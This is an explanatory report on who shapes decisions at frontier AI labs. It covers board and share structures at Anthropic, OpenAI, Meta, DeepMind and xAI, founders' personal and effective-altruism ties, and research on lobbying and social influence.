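# Who can influence frontier AI labs: insiders, governments and the wider public

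## Who decides what a frontier AI lab does?

A frontier AI lab is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, programs that can write, code, analyse and carry out tasks on almost any subject. Discussions of these labs usually include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini; Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram; and xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023.

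Executives at frontier AI labs make most of the important decisions. Many others try to influence those decisions, including employees, investors, government ministers, safety researchers, trade unions and churches. Some use legal powers or money, while others rely on publicity or on knowing a founder. Observers disagree about which methods work and how much influence depends on friendship and shared background.

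### The decisions at stake

Pretraining, the first stage of building a model, takes a large share of a lab's computing power, so deciding what to train and when commits the company long before the public sees anything. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January. According to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI, he wanted the time to improve security and alignment, which is how well a model's behaviour matches what people intend.

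Once a model is finished, a lab decides separately whether to keep it to itself, sell access to it, or publish its weights, the numbers that make it work, for anyone to download and alter. Meta, for example, published the weights of its Llama models. A company cannot recall weights once people have copied them.

Someone also has to decide what a model will refuse to do. In La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, said that models from Anthropic and OpenAI had gone from answering almost any question, including dangerous ones, to being much more cautious. She wondered whether competition from Chinese models would make the companies reconsider that caution.

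Customers can also influence a lab. Anthropic's usage policy bars anyone from using its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. When the company said so publicly in February 2026, President Trump ordered the federal government to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon formally labelled the company a supply-chain risk, according to Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic’s Founders Slipped A Chilling Warning Into Their IPO Letter* (2026). Anthropic told investors that the policy had cost it revenue.

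Labs also choose which laws to back. Anthropic supported SB 53, a California law that makes large developers publish their safety practices, and later shared with Congress a draft bill that would have overridden parts of state law. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) covered both moves and doubted that the draft bill was clearly better than no bill.

### Who holds formal power

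In an ordinary company, shareholders elect a board of directors, which appoints a chief executive to run the business. *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic's 2023 account of its governance, explains that this arrangement pushes boards towards profit because only shareholders can elect, remove or sue directors. Customers, workers and suppliers can at least bargain over terms, but the general public has no contract with the company to bargain over, even though a dangerous model could harm them.

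One or two founders ultimately hold formal power at Meta, Google DeepMind and xAI. Mark Zuckerberg is Meta's chief executive and chairman, and he holds a majority of its votes through shares that carry ten votes each. Shareholder activists raised children's safety at Meta's annual meetings for years while the company pushed back. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns over the same issue, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*.

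Google DeepMind is a division of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Its head, Demis Hassabis, answers to Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold about half of the votes. DeepMind's leaders spent years asking for a more independent legal structure after Google bought the company in 2014, but Google ended the talks in 2021. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO* noted that xAI now belongs to SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, and that SpaceX's stock market listing in 2026 concentrated power with Musk.

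OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, and a nonprofit still oversees it. Since October 2025 the OpenAI Foundation has had the power to appoint and remove the directors of the business. The business is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. A committee of the Foundation's board can order the company to hold back a model on safety grounds. Nearly the same people sat on both boards when the arrangement began, so the Foundation was a weaker outside check than its formal powers suggest. The terms of the arrangement rest partly on an agreement with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. A critic quoted by Fortune (2026) expected OpenAI to ask for changes to that agreement if the structure got in the way of a stock market listing.

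Having the legal authority to make a decision also doesn't guarantee that the decision will last. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* (2024) describes the best-known case, in which OpenAI's directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and he returned five days later.

### Anthropic's trust after the stock market listing

Anthropic, whose seven co-founders had all worked at OpenAI, is also a public benefit corporation, but it answers in part to a Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust's five trustees have no financial stake in the company, and their main power is to elect directors through a special class of stock. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, set out the original timetable, under which the trustees would elect one of five directors at first, then two, then three.

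The company filed Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document US regulators require before a company sells shares to the public, on 26 October. Trading began on 19 November, after an initial public offering that raised $81 billion, the largest on record. The listing kept the trustees' power to elect directors and set it among four other classes of stock. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, also found a model for it at the New York Times. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explained what each class can do:

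| Class | Who holds it | What it can vote on |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, among others | One vote per share; 49.9% of the general vote in total |
| F | Founder LLC, an entity made up of the seven co-founders | One share with 50.1% of the general vote |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors; no general vote |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | No general vote |
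| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few special matters |

Each co-founder has one vote inside Founder LLC, so any four of the seven can direct its 50.1% of the votes, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* pointed out. Public investors would lose a general vote even if they all voted the same way. The founders' share also decides the board seats that the trust does not fill.

The trustees cannot dismiss Dario Amodei themselves. A company spokesperson confirmed this to TheWrap in 2023 for *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*, and NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* found the same limit in the 2026 prospectus. To remove him, the trustees would have to elect directors willing to do so. This is still a substantial power, because a board majority elected by the trust could in principle replace the chief executive against the founders' wishes.

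However, Anthropic disclosed in 2023 that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. It defended this as a failsafe for an experimental arrangement but did not publish the required thresholds. An online essay, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, argued that outsiders could not judge the trust's strength without them. Fortune, reporting on an academic paper that compared Anthropic with OpenAI, treated investors' ability to override the trust as the key difference between the two companies.

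Anthropic's 2026 S-1 filing clarified the trust's power and made it look weaker. Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees can overrule the trust if they vote together. Anthropic described the trust in July 2026 as "a check on how Anthropic develops and deploys AI", but if Mowshowitz is right, the people whose work the trustees oversee can currently override that check.

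Once enough founders leave, the founders' share and the employees' shares expire together, and Mowshowitz expects the trust to run the company from then on. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board would then split into three groups with staggered three-year terms, a long-standing defence against hostile takeovers. Anthropic's trust therefore looks weaker now than it would be later, although Amodei has said that the dangerous period is now.

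Who sits on the trust matters all the same. Anthropic's board chose the first trustees, and the trustees elect their successors. UA.News' *Astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs joins Anthropic trust* listed the members in October 2026: Stubbs himself, from Harvard; Neil Buddy Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who heads the Center for a New American Security, a think tank; and Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve. One seat was still empty. Mowshowitz sees in them "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". (At least two of the first five trustees had ties to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good, and to which Anthropic's leaders were close.)

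The trust's power over the board makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules, which exempts it from having a fully independent committee to nominate directors. Anthropic is using the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and Dario's sister, on that committee. The board also has a safety and risk committee, whose members at the time of the filing were Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official.

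No regulator, customer or voter elects a director at any of the five labs. Public benefit status gives these groups little power, because directors have wide latitude to decide what counts as a benefit and only shareholders can sue them over it.

### Access and influence

People without a vote can still affect decisions if those who have one listen to them. A person has access when the people who decide listen to them, whether or not anything changes. A person has influence when a decision comes out differently because of them. A channel of influence is the route by which this happens, such as a friendship, a job, a contract, a lawsuit or a law. Access is easy to observe because meetings leave photographs and calendar entries, but identifying influence requires judging what would have happened without the meeting.

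Political scientists studying lobbying met the same problem. In the late 1970s Wyn Grant divided British pressure groups into insiders and outsiders. Officials accept insider groups as legitimate and consult them regularly, and in return the groups follow certain rules, such as being discreet. Outsider groups either cannot win that status or do not want it, and they turn to publicity and protest. William Maloney, Grant Jordan and Andrew McLaughlin objected in 1994 that this scheme confused a group's status with its strategy, since a group that officials consult every month may still organise a march. They added that officials consult so widely that many insider groups are only "peripheral insiders", with access but little influence.

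Grant was writing about governments, and a different distinction is more useful for companies. Here, an insider is someone who reaches lab leaders through employment or through personal and professional ties. Civil society means organised groups outside government and business, such as unions, charities, churches and campaigns. A person can be both an insider and part of civil society, such as the head of a charity who once shared a house with a lab's founder.

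The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that people unhappy with an organisation can leave, which he called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. A complaint carries more weight when the person making it could plausibly leave, but if the most dissatisfied people leave early, the organisation loses its sharpest critics. Loyalty slows departures and gives complaints time to work. An engineer can resign from Anthropic and join a rival, a customer can switch from ChatGPT to Gemini, and an investor can sell. People who fear what a powerful model might do to the world cannot avoid the harm by leaving, since it would reach even those who never used the model, so they have to rely on voice from outside the lab.

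### How to tell influence from coincidence

Labs change their minds often, and after almost any change somebody claims the credit. Four questions help to sort the claims.

1. Did the decision follow the pressure? If the lab had already made or scheduled the change, the pressure did not cause it.
2. What did the decision-makers say moved them? Private emails and sworn testimony are worth more than press releases, because executives have reasons to thank some people in public and ignore others.
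3. What else could explain the decision? A rival's launch, a technical fault, a lawyer's warning or a shortage of chips can produce the same result at the same moment.
4. Did the change cost the lab anything? A company that gives up money or time is less likely to be making a gesture.

Cost is the hardest of these to judge. Amodei has listed choices that he says were expensive for Anthropic, including aggressive filters on biology questions, a refusal to sell to companies based in China, and the clash with the Pentagon. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz agreed that they were costly but thought that other legitimate considerations had forced the company to make several of them. Amodei also presented the training delay as a significant concession, yet Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day he announced it. A change that costs a lab little may still result from real influence, but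 it is harder to distinguish from public relations.

An invented case shows how to use the questions together. A lab named Larkfield plans to launch a voice-copying tool on 1 June. In March an actors' union publishes an open letter against it, and in April the union's president has dinner with Larkfield's chief executive. In May the company postpones the launch to September and adds a rule that the tool will copy a voice only with the speaker's recorded consent. The chief executive thanks the union in a blog post.

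Both changes follow the pressure, and the person who made them credits the union, but the third question distinguishes them. Minutes from February, which emerge later in a lawsuit, show that the tool had failed a security test and that engineers had already asked for three more months. The union had nothing to do with the delay, which cost Larkfield a summer of sales. The consent rule is in no plan before April. It first appears in a draft two days after the dinner, beside a note in which the chief executive repeats the president's argument. Neither the law nor any rival required the rule, and it cost the company very little.

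On this evidence, the union had access and influenced the consent rule but not the delay. It is harder to say whether that influence came from the letter or the dinner, since the president might not have got the invitation without the letter.

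## Whom do lab leaders know?

Several leaders of frontier AI labs knew one another before the labs existed. Some shared a house or had worked at the same start-up, and a few investors funded almost all of the companies. Journalists and critics have pieced these ties together from interviews, court exhibits, company announcements and, in one case, a wedding website. Anthropic's network looks denser than the others, perhaps partly because it has drawn the closest scrutiny.

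### Anthropic: a house, a marriage and a former employer

In 2016 Dario Amodei, then an AI researcher at Google, lived in a group house in San Francisco. His housemates included his sister Daniela, who worked at the payments company Stripe, and her fiancé, Holden Karnofsky. Karnofsky had co-founded GiveWell, which studies how much good charities do with their money, in 2007. He later ran Open Philanthropy, a foundation that spends the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It became one of the largest funders of effective altruism (EA). Amodei also shared a house with Karnofsky and Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI on human feedback, while Amodei and Christiano were both advising the foundation.

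A 2026 Wall Street Journal article, republished by To Vima, describes life in the house based on interviews with people close to both companies. Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, had met Daniela at Stripe and often visited. One day he argued that if AI was going to change everyone's life, its makers should tell all 300 million Americans. Dario and Karnofsky doubted that they should broadcast their boldest expectations, and Dario preferred to tell the government first. The people who remember this conversation have since become rivals, so they may now recall the disagreement as sharper than it was.

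Dario joined OpenAI in mid-2016, and Brockman later recruited Daniela. Karnofsky, who is Daniela's husband and Dario's brother-in-law, sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021. For part of that time, both siblings were senior managers there. In late 2020 the Amodeis and nearly a dozen colleagues left, and seven of them co-founded Anthropic. The founders have usually said they left because of a disagreement over safety. The Journal's sources also described fights over power and credit, and said that Dario refused to keep working with Brockman. Five years later the seven were still working together, and The Straits Times noted that some of them had known each other for more than a decade.

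Karnofsky followed them in January 2025. Anthropic did not announce it, but a spokesperson confirmed it for *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei’s husband* (Mathews and Goldman, 2025). His work included the company's responsible scaling policy, its rules for managing risk as its models become more capable. Others have since made the same move, including the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who had led an Open Philanthropy team studying how soon and how dangerously AI might develop. He announced in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025) that he would help design Claude's character.

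The giving pledges are public. In 2009 the Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge to give at least a tenth of their income to effective charities. Dario Amodei was the 43rd person to sign. Amanda Askell, a philosopher who works on Claude's character and was once married to MacAskill, was the 67th.

Each of the first five members of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust also had some connection to Karnofsky's organisations:

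| First trustee | Connection |
|---|---|
| Jason Matheny, head of the RAND Corporation, a think tank | Earlier started a research centre with over $40 million from Open Philanthropy |
| Kanika Bahl, head of the charity Evidence Action | Her charity received over $100 million from Open Philanthropy in seven years |
| Neil Buddy Shah, head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative | Managing director of GiveWell for two and a half years |
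| Paul Christiano, AI safety researcher | Adviser to Open Philanthropy from 2012; married to Ajeya Cotra, who worked on AI there |
| Zach Robinson, later head of the Centre for Effective Altruism | Worked at Open Philanthropy for three years, partly as chief of staff |

The connections vary in strength. A health charity that wins a grant has a weaker tie to the funder than a former chief of staff does, and Christiano's friendship with the Amodeis was much closer than either. By October 2026 Shah was the only one of the original five trustees still serving, and KSL identified him as the trust's chair. According to a source of the reporter Cory Weinberg, the trustees often attend Anthropic's board meetings and advise on safety and policy, so a seat on the trust brings regular access as well as votes.

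### OpenAI and the start-up world

In 2005, after leaving Stanford without a degree, Sam Altman joined the first class of Y Combinator, Silicon Valley's best-known programme for investing in start-ups. He was its president when he helped to found OpenAI in 2015. Stripe, where Brockman and Daniela Amodei met, was also a Y Combinator company.

In May 2015, according to emails that emerged in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Altman suggested to Musk that Y Combinator start a Manhattan Project for AI, so that someone other than Google would build the technology first. When OpenAI launched that December, its listed donors included Altman, Brockman, Musk, Y Combinator co-founder Jessica Livingston, and the investors Reid Hoffman and Peter Thiel. Hoffman, Thiel and Musk had all been at PayPal around the turn of the century. Musk was the main donor until he left in early 2018.

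OpenAI also had EA ties, beginning with Karnofsky's seat on the board. VentureBeat wrote in December 2023 that all the outside directors who had just dismissed Altman had connections to the movement, but one of them, Adam D'Angelo, had no known role in it. D'Angelo was a school friend of Mark Zuckerberg and became Facebook's chief technology officer before co-founding the question-and-answer site Quora.

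Shivon Zilis, the mother of several of Musk's children, sat on OpenAI's board from 2020 until 2023, the year Musk founded xAI.

### DeepMind and the British establishment

DeepMind's founders met through university and family. Demis Hassabis met Shane Legg, a researcher from New Zealand, at University College London, where Hassabis earned a doctorate in neuroscience after studying computer science at Cambridge. Mustafa Suleyman, the third founder, was a childhood friend of Hassabis's brother and had worked on human rights policy for the mayor of London.

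Hassabis also has closer links to a national government than most of his rivals had when they started. In 2018 the British government appointed him an adviser to its new Office for AI. According to the government's published list of participants, he attended meetings of SAGE, the committee of scientists that advised ministers during the Covid-19 pandemic. He received a knighthood in 2024, months before he shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

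DeepMind's first money came from California, however. Hassabis has said he went to a 2010 conference on superhuman AI to meet Thiel, whose firm Founders Fund became an early investor. The journalist Jasmine Sun, retelling Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis in an interview with 80,000 Hours, credited the investment to Luke Nosek, a partner at the firm. In her account, other venture capitalists refused to fund scientists with no product or business plan, and Thiel thought the idea crazy, but Nosek backed it because he believed a machine with general intelligence was possible. Nosek later co-founded Gigafund, and The Information described him and his partner there as "Elon Musk investors".

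### Meta, xAI and the investors they share

At Meta and xAI, the leader's own circle matters more than any wider movement. Zuckerberg holds a majority of Meta's votes with less than 15% of its shares, by Weinberg's account, so the company's directors mostly advise him. They have included the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, a director since 2008, and Patrick Collison, a co-founder of Stripe, who joined in 2025. That year Zuckerberg hired a new head for his AI work, Alexandr Wang, whose data company, Scale AI, had gone through Y Combinator.

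Musk has raised money for xAI from investors who had already backed his other companies. The backers xAI publicly listed in 2024 included Andreessen Horowitz and Valor Equity Partners, whose founder, Antonio Gracias, is a friend of Musk's and a director of SpaceX.

Thiel has a link to all five labs. He was the first outside investor in Facebook, now Meta, and sat on its board until 2022. He pledged money to OpenAI at its launch, and his firm backed both DeepMind and SpaceX, xAI's parent company. His connection to Anthropic is weaker and predates the company. According to Mint's *Meet the five Anthropic co-founders* (2026), his foundation gave Christopher Olah, now one of Anthropic's seven co-founders, $100,000 to do independent research when he was 19. None of this shows that Thiel has changed a decision at any lab. But Anthropic's connections are not unusual in an industry that so few people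 financed at the start.

### How close is Anthropic to effective altruism?

Anthropic's leaders have played down the connection to effective altruism. In a 2025 interview with Wired, Daniela Amodei said she was not an expert on effective altruism, did not "identify with that terminology" and thought the term a bit outdated. Askell said she had met effective altruists at the company but that it was "not a theme of the organization". Dario has told interviewers that he is not a member.

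These answers annoyed some members of the movement. One of them set out the pledges, the shared house, the trustees' careers and the early investors on its main online forum. Those investors included Moskovitz and Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency trader later convicted of fraud. This critic accepted that the Amodeis might not call themselves effective altruists, but complained that their evasiveness about facts anyone could check made it harder to trust them when more was at stake. Another participant found Daniela and Karnofsky's 2017 wedding page, where the couple had written that they were both excited about effective altruism.

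Other members thought it was unfair to quote a wedding page. An Anthropic employee who identifies as an effective altruist gave a more substantial defence, saying that a journalist looking for contradictions can make almost anyone look bad. But the employee conceded that the quotations were misleading on their own, and judged Anthropic far closer to effective altruism than almost any other large firm, though much less close than the movement's own organisations.

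People who resist drawing conclusions from the ties argue that knowing someone is poor evidence of agreeing with them. One participant in a separate online discussion said that members of rival camps in the San Francisco Bay Area date each other and work for each other's organisations while disagreeing sharply, and that Anthropic's leaders hold very different views from most effective altruists who work on AI safety. Some of Anthropic's harshest critics also come from the effective altruism movement. Sella Nevo, a RAND researcher, told VentureBeat in 2023 that effective altruists were for years among the few people discussing AI safety, so anyone who had worked on it for long had probably dealt with them.

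In reply, another participant claimed that Anthropic employed more than half of the movement's safety researchers, weighted by talent. When someone challenged the figure, the participant put it at around 55%, based on private spreadsheets and conversations. This estimate depends on one person's judgement of who is talented and who belongs to the movement. Even an exact figure would measure only where people work, not whether they agree with their employer.

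Anthropic has reason to keep its distance from effective altruism, because the label has become a political liability. For *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (2026), Curi and Caputo obtained a memo that circulated in the White House that September. Its author, a political adviser to Donald Trump, called the family ties "The Anthropic knot" and listed Dario among the people who had built the movement's network, which exaggerates his part. *Effective Altruism* (2026), an Agence France-Presse explainer in The Standard, traced the movement to the philosopher Peter Singer, Karnofsky and his GiveWell partner, and MacAskill and Ord. Dario was an early supporter, and Daniela has remembered him as a fan of GiveWell in about 2007.

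Critics on the left and in the technology press make a similar complaint. After Anthropic's stock market listing, Alex Shultz argued in *With Anthropic's IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad* (2026) that the company now employed many very rich people who were openly effective altruists, "hiding in plain sight" or at least curious about the movement. The claim that some are hiding is hard to test, since a denial would count as evidence for it.

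The critics have the stronger case on the narrow question of candour. Daniela may well not think of herself as an effective altruist now, but, being married to Karnofsky, she knows a good deal about the movement. Friendships from 2016 cannot settle the separate question of whether the movement's ideas guide the company.

### Who works at the labs

Most lab staff never lived on Delano Avenue. Anthropic alone had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, according to Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi. Figures on where staff studied are scarce, so descriptions tend to rely on the founders, most of whom had an elite technical education. Tom Brown has two degrees from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Jared Kaplan studied at Stanford and Harvard. Dario Amodei went to Caltech, Princeton and Stanford before working at the Chinese search company Baidu, according to Big Technology.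 Many of them then worked for the same few employers, above all Google and OpenAI.

Most of the labs are also in the San Francisco Bay Area. OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in San Francisco, Meta's is in nearby Menlo Park, and xAI started in the same region. DeepMind, however, is in London.

Sun, who lives in San Francisco, has done the most detailed recent reporting on what these people believe. For one project she interviewed researchers from the frontier labs, some of them friends and some strangers, about how they expected AI to affect the world. Each interview lasted about an hour and was off the record. She described the results in June 2026 to 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that grew out of effective altruism.

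She asked them, among other things, what advice they would give an ordinary 17-year-old with average grades. Almost all of them, whatever their politics, said they had no idea. Most people she knows in the industry expect AI to displace workers on a large scale within a few years, and she said it was not uncommon for lab researchers to think there was perhaps a 10% chance that the technology would kill everyone.

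Sun then asked why they were building AI. The most common answer was hope, since many believe AI will cure diseases and make goods so cheap that people can live well without working. Others said someone would build it anyway, so a careful person might as well take part. Money was another reason. Labs have offered a few researchers packages worth around $100 million, and Sun described a half-joking fear of falling into a "permanent underclass", meaning everyone who owns no share of AI when human work loses its value. A friend of hers, a doctoral student at Berkeley, said about half of her cohort had finished early to take jobs at labs.

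Sun also met a few influential people who cared little whether humans stay in charge. One told her at a conference that he worried the "monkeys", meaning humans, would still be running things. She stressed that this was a minority view.

Her interviewer, Zershaaneh Qureshi, suspected that some of this was posturing. Sun agreed that people exaggerate but said they also choose jobs based on these beliefs. Her evidence is also limited because nobody can check off-the-record interviews, she did not draw a random sample, and the story about Berkeley is second-hand and concerns a single cohort. Her evidence is best read as an account of what well-connected researchers tell a journalist they trust.

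### Who is missing

The clearest figures on who is absent cover sex and race, but they are old. In 2019 Sarah Myers West, Meredith Whittaker and Kate Crawford of the AI Now Institute, a research centre in New York, reported that women made up 15% of AI research staff at Facebook and 10% at Google. Black employees were 4% of Facebook's whole workforce and 2.5% of Google's. One of Anthropic's seven co-founders is a woman, and all twelve members of xAI's founding team were men.

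The think tank MacroPolo found that slightly more of the leading AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had taken their first degree in China than in the United States. These people share a profession more than a nationality. Sociologists call the tendency to associate with similar people homophily, and a shared liking for numbers may have brought this group together as much as friendship did. The philosopher Theodore Lechterman told Agence France-Presse he thought effective altruism's reliance on data made it appeal more to engineers and entrepreneurs than to humanities graduates. The group does include philosophers, such as Askell and Carlsmith.

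Anthropic in particular has few political conservatives around it, at least in the White House's view. Curi and Caputo reported that officials there and their allies saw a staff full of Democrats and "strange Californians", and that officials advised against a meeting between Dario Amodei and Trump when Anthropic employees asked about one. Anthropic's board does include Chris Liddell, a former Trump official.

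Social class and occupation are harder to measure, and Sun's impressions are the best available guide. In the interview highlights that Qureshi published, she said that most people "don't know anyone who works in an AI lab", so they cannot tell a friend there what worries them. She also thought that researchers' insularity led them to misjudge what the public wants. Many of her San Francisco acquaintances look forward to living at leisure on a universal basic income, a regular state payment to everyone, but the idea is unpopular in polls because most Americans want to work.

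The biographies of the labs' founders almost never mention unions, churches or community groups. Most office workers, whose jobs the researchers expect AI to take first, have no union to speak for them. People in poor countries are connected to lab leaders mainly through trustees such as Shah, who has spent his career running programmes on their behalf.

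## How do personal ties turn into influence?

A chief executive's friend can raise a worry over dinner, and so has better access than a stranger who has to hope that someone passes on a letter. It is less obvious that the friend's argument also counts for more, or why it would. Economists and political scientists have studied this mainly among legislators, lobbyists and business school graduates, so applying their results to AI labs takes some inference.

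### Identity, status and relationships

In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2014), the legal scholar James Kwak tried to explain why American bank regulators had for most of two decades given the financial industry what it asked for. Regulatory capture happens when regulation comes to serve the industry instead of the public. The traditional explanation is that officials act out of self-interest, because they want a bribe, a bigger budget or a well-paid job later. Kwak thought this was incomplete because many officials seemed to believe that deregulation was good for the country. He looked for ways contact with bankers could have shaped that belief, and called the process cultural capture.

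According to Kwak, people are more willing to adopt a position when it comes from someone in their own group, of higher status, or in their social network. He imagined an official meeting a lawyer for an investment bank. The official may see her as one of his own because they went to the same law school, look up to her because she earns several times his salary, and want to stay on good terms because their children are at school together. Any one of these could affect him without the others. An official who identifies strongly as a civil servant and distrusts the interests she represents might still want to stay on good terms because he sees her regularly at the school.

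Kwak wrote about regulators, so applying his account to executives is an inference. The experiments he relied on involved students, soldiers and shop workers, so there is no reason to think that executives are immune. But the word "capture" has force because regulators have a duty to the public, whereas chief executives may take advice from almost anyone. Chief executives are also often more powerful than their friends, so the friends may defer to them.

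### Why a friend's argument carries weight

People deciding whether to delay an AI model can't check every claim about its dangers, so their decision depends heavily on whom they believe. In an experiment that Kwak cites, the Swiss army had placed trainee officers in platoons at random. The trainees trusted members of their own platoon more than members of other platoons, and behaved more honestly towards them. Because the groups were random, shared opinions could not explain the difference.

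Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023), in *The Limits of Lobbying*, tested whether a briefing's effect depends on who gives it. In a southern US state legislature in 2016, a campaigner for veterans and a staff member of the legislature's Veterans' Caucus gave the same kind of briefing on veterans' bills to randomly chosen legislators. The campaigner's briefings had no detectable effect on whether legislators co-sponsored the bills. The staff member's briefings raised support by about 4 percentage points, after adjusting for differences between the bills. In three more experiments in a northern state, professional lobbyists for colleges sent legislators research, which did not sway them either.

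The campaigner was already known in the legislature, where he had been an intern, and he had interviewed its members on his television show. Legislators met him readily, but they seem to have discounted what he told them because he wanted something. If lab leaders react the same way, a campaigner they know may get a meeting but persuade them less than a colleague with the same facts would.

Relying on people like oneself can be sensible. *Social Learning with Endogenous Information and the Countervailing Effects of Homophily* (Aybas and Jackson, 2026) models people who learn from how their friends' choices turn out. Homophily, the tendency to associate with similar people, improves the quality of that information, because the experience of someone similar is a better guide to one's own prospects. A lab founder deciding how to organise a security team, for example, probably learns more from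 another founder than from someone in an unrelated job. But in the model, homophily can also lead people to take actions that generate less information for everyone to learn from.

Friends also share a vocabulary. Kwak gives the example of a dispute over credit card late fees. An official who thinks of herself as a steward of efficient markets will readily accept that unrestricted fees lower the overall cost of credit, while one who sees himself as a defender of ordinary people against big companies will resist the same argument, even though both want customers to be better off. People at AI labs often discuss risk in terms of probabilities and thresholds, meaning the levels of ability at which a model needs extra safeguards. A safety researcher can easily put a concern in those terms. A union official who talks about dignity at work may have an equally serious concern that nobody at the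 lab knows how to weigh.

Status influences people even when it is irrelevant to the matter at hand. In one experiment, researchers gave some players a star, supposedly for doing well in a trivia quiz but in fact almost at random, and other players then offered the stars more money in a bargaining game. In one society described by anthropologists, people listen more to great turtle hunters on public matters. Kwak thought that bankers had benefited from their wealth, the glamour of finance, and the Nobel laureates whose theories supported deregulation. Lab leaders are already rich, so scientific fame or a record of founding companies may impress them more than money does. If so, they would listen more to a celebrated computer scientist than to a labour economist they had never heard of, even about employment.

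Recruitment changes who is present for later decisions. In *Executive Networks and Firm Policies* (2013), the economist Kelly Shue studied graduates of Harvard Business School, including a clique of eleven friends from the class of 1949. One of them, Peter McColough, who later ran Xerox, got his first job by having another member pass on his CV. Holden Karnofsky and Joe Carlsmith took a similar path from Open Philanthropy to Anthropic, although both had already worked on AI risk for years. Hiring a friend can bring an outside view into the company, but it makes the friend depend on the company for a salary.

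People also dislike letting down those they will see again. Kwak reports a study in which supermarket cashiers' speed depended on the productivity of the cashiers sitting behind them. The effect disappeared when their shifts rarely overlapped, which suggests that the cashiers cared about the opinion of people they would keep meeting. Steve Randy Waldman, a blogger, noticed the effect in himself after meeting US Treasury officials in 2009. He wrote, "I have been corrupted, a little." The only material benefit he received was cookies, but he left feeling more sympathetic to his hosts.

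*Social Lobbying* (2022) reports an experiment in which a lobbying firm in a US state legislature chose at random which legislators to lobby in social settings, which to lobby in their offices and which to leave alone. Those it met socially were more likely to support the client's policy in public, by about 12 percentage points according to Camp and colleagues. Sadhwani and Lopez, two of the researchers, warned that this might leave ordinary voters "out in the cold". But public support is fairly easy for a politician to give, and the experiment does not establish that a dinner would change a harder decision.

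At a lab, the wish not to disappoint people could influence both founders and their friends. A founder who has promised old friends to be careful may find it embarrassing to break that promise. A friend who enjoys being consulted may soften a criticism to keep that access, much as Wyn Grant's insider groups do.

### What a connection is worth in Washington

The best measurements of personal connections come from American politics, where lobbyists must report their clients and fees. Many lobbyists used to work for members of Congress. These former staffers earn more than other lobbyists, but that might be because they are more able or know how laws get made, rather than because of whom they know.

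Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2012), in *Revolving Door Lobbyists*, separated these explanations by looking at what happened when a lobbyist's former boss left Congress. The lobbyist lost a contact in office but kept the same skills and experience. Using records from 1998 to 2008, they compared 88 lobbyists who lost a connection to a senator and 145 who lost one to a House member with lobbyists whose connections had not changed, taking account of the politicians' party and chamber.

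Blanes i Vidal and colleagues found that when a senator left office, the revenue of lobbyists with ties to that senator fell by 24% on average, or about $182,000 a year for a typical lobbyist. The drop came within six months, and revenue did not recover. The effect was smaller for ties to House members and could not be distinguished from zero. Losses were larger when the departing politician had sat on a powerful committee, such as those that control taxes and spending. Clients were evidently paying for a link to someone currently in power. They may have overestimated what the link could achieve, though, since fees reflect what clients expect, not how senators vote.

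*Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?* (Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi, 2014) compares the roles of connections and expertise in lobbying, using records of about 37,000 lobbyists. It counts a lobbyist as connected to a politician if the lobbyist had donated to that politician's campaign. When a politician moved from a health committee to a defence committee, connected lobbyists tended to start working on defence too, which a subject specialist would have had little reason to do.

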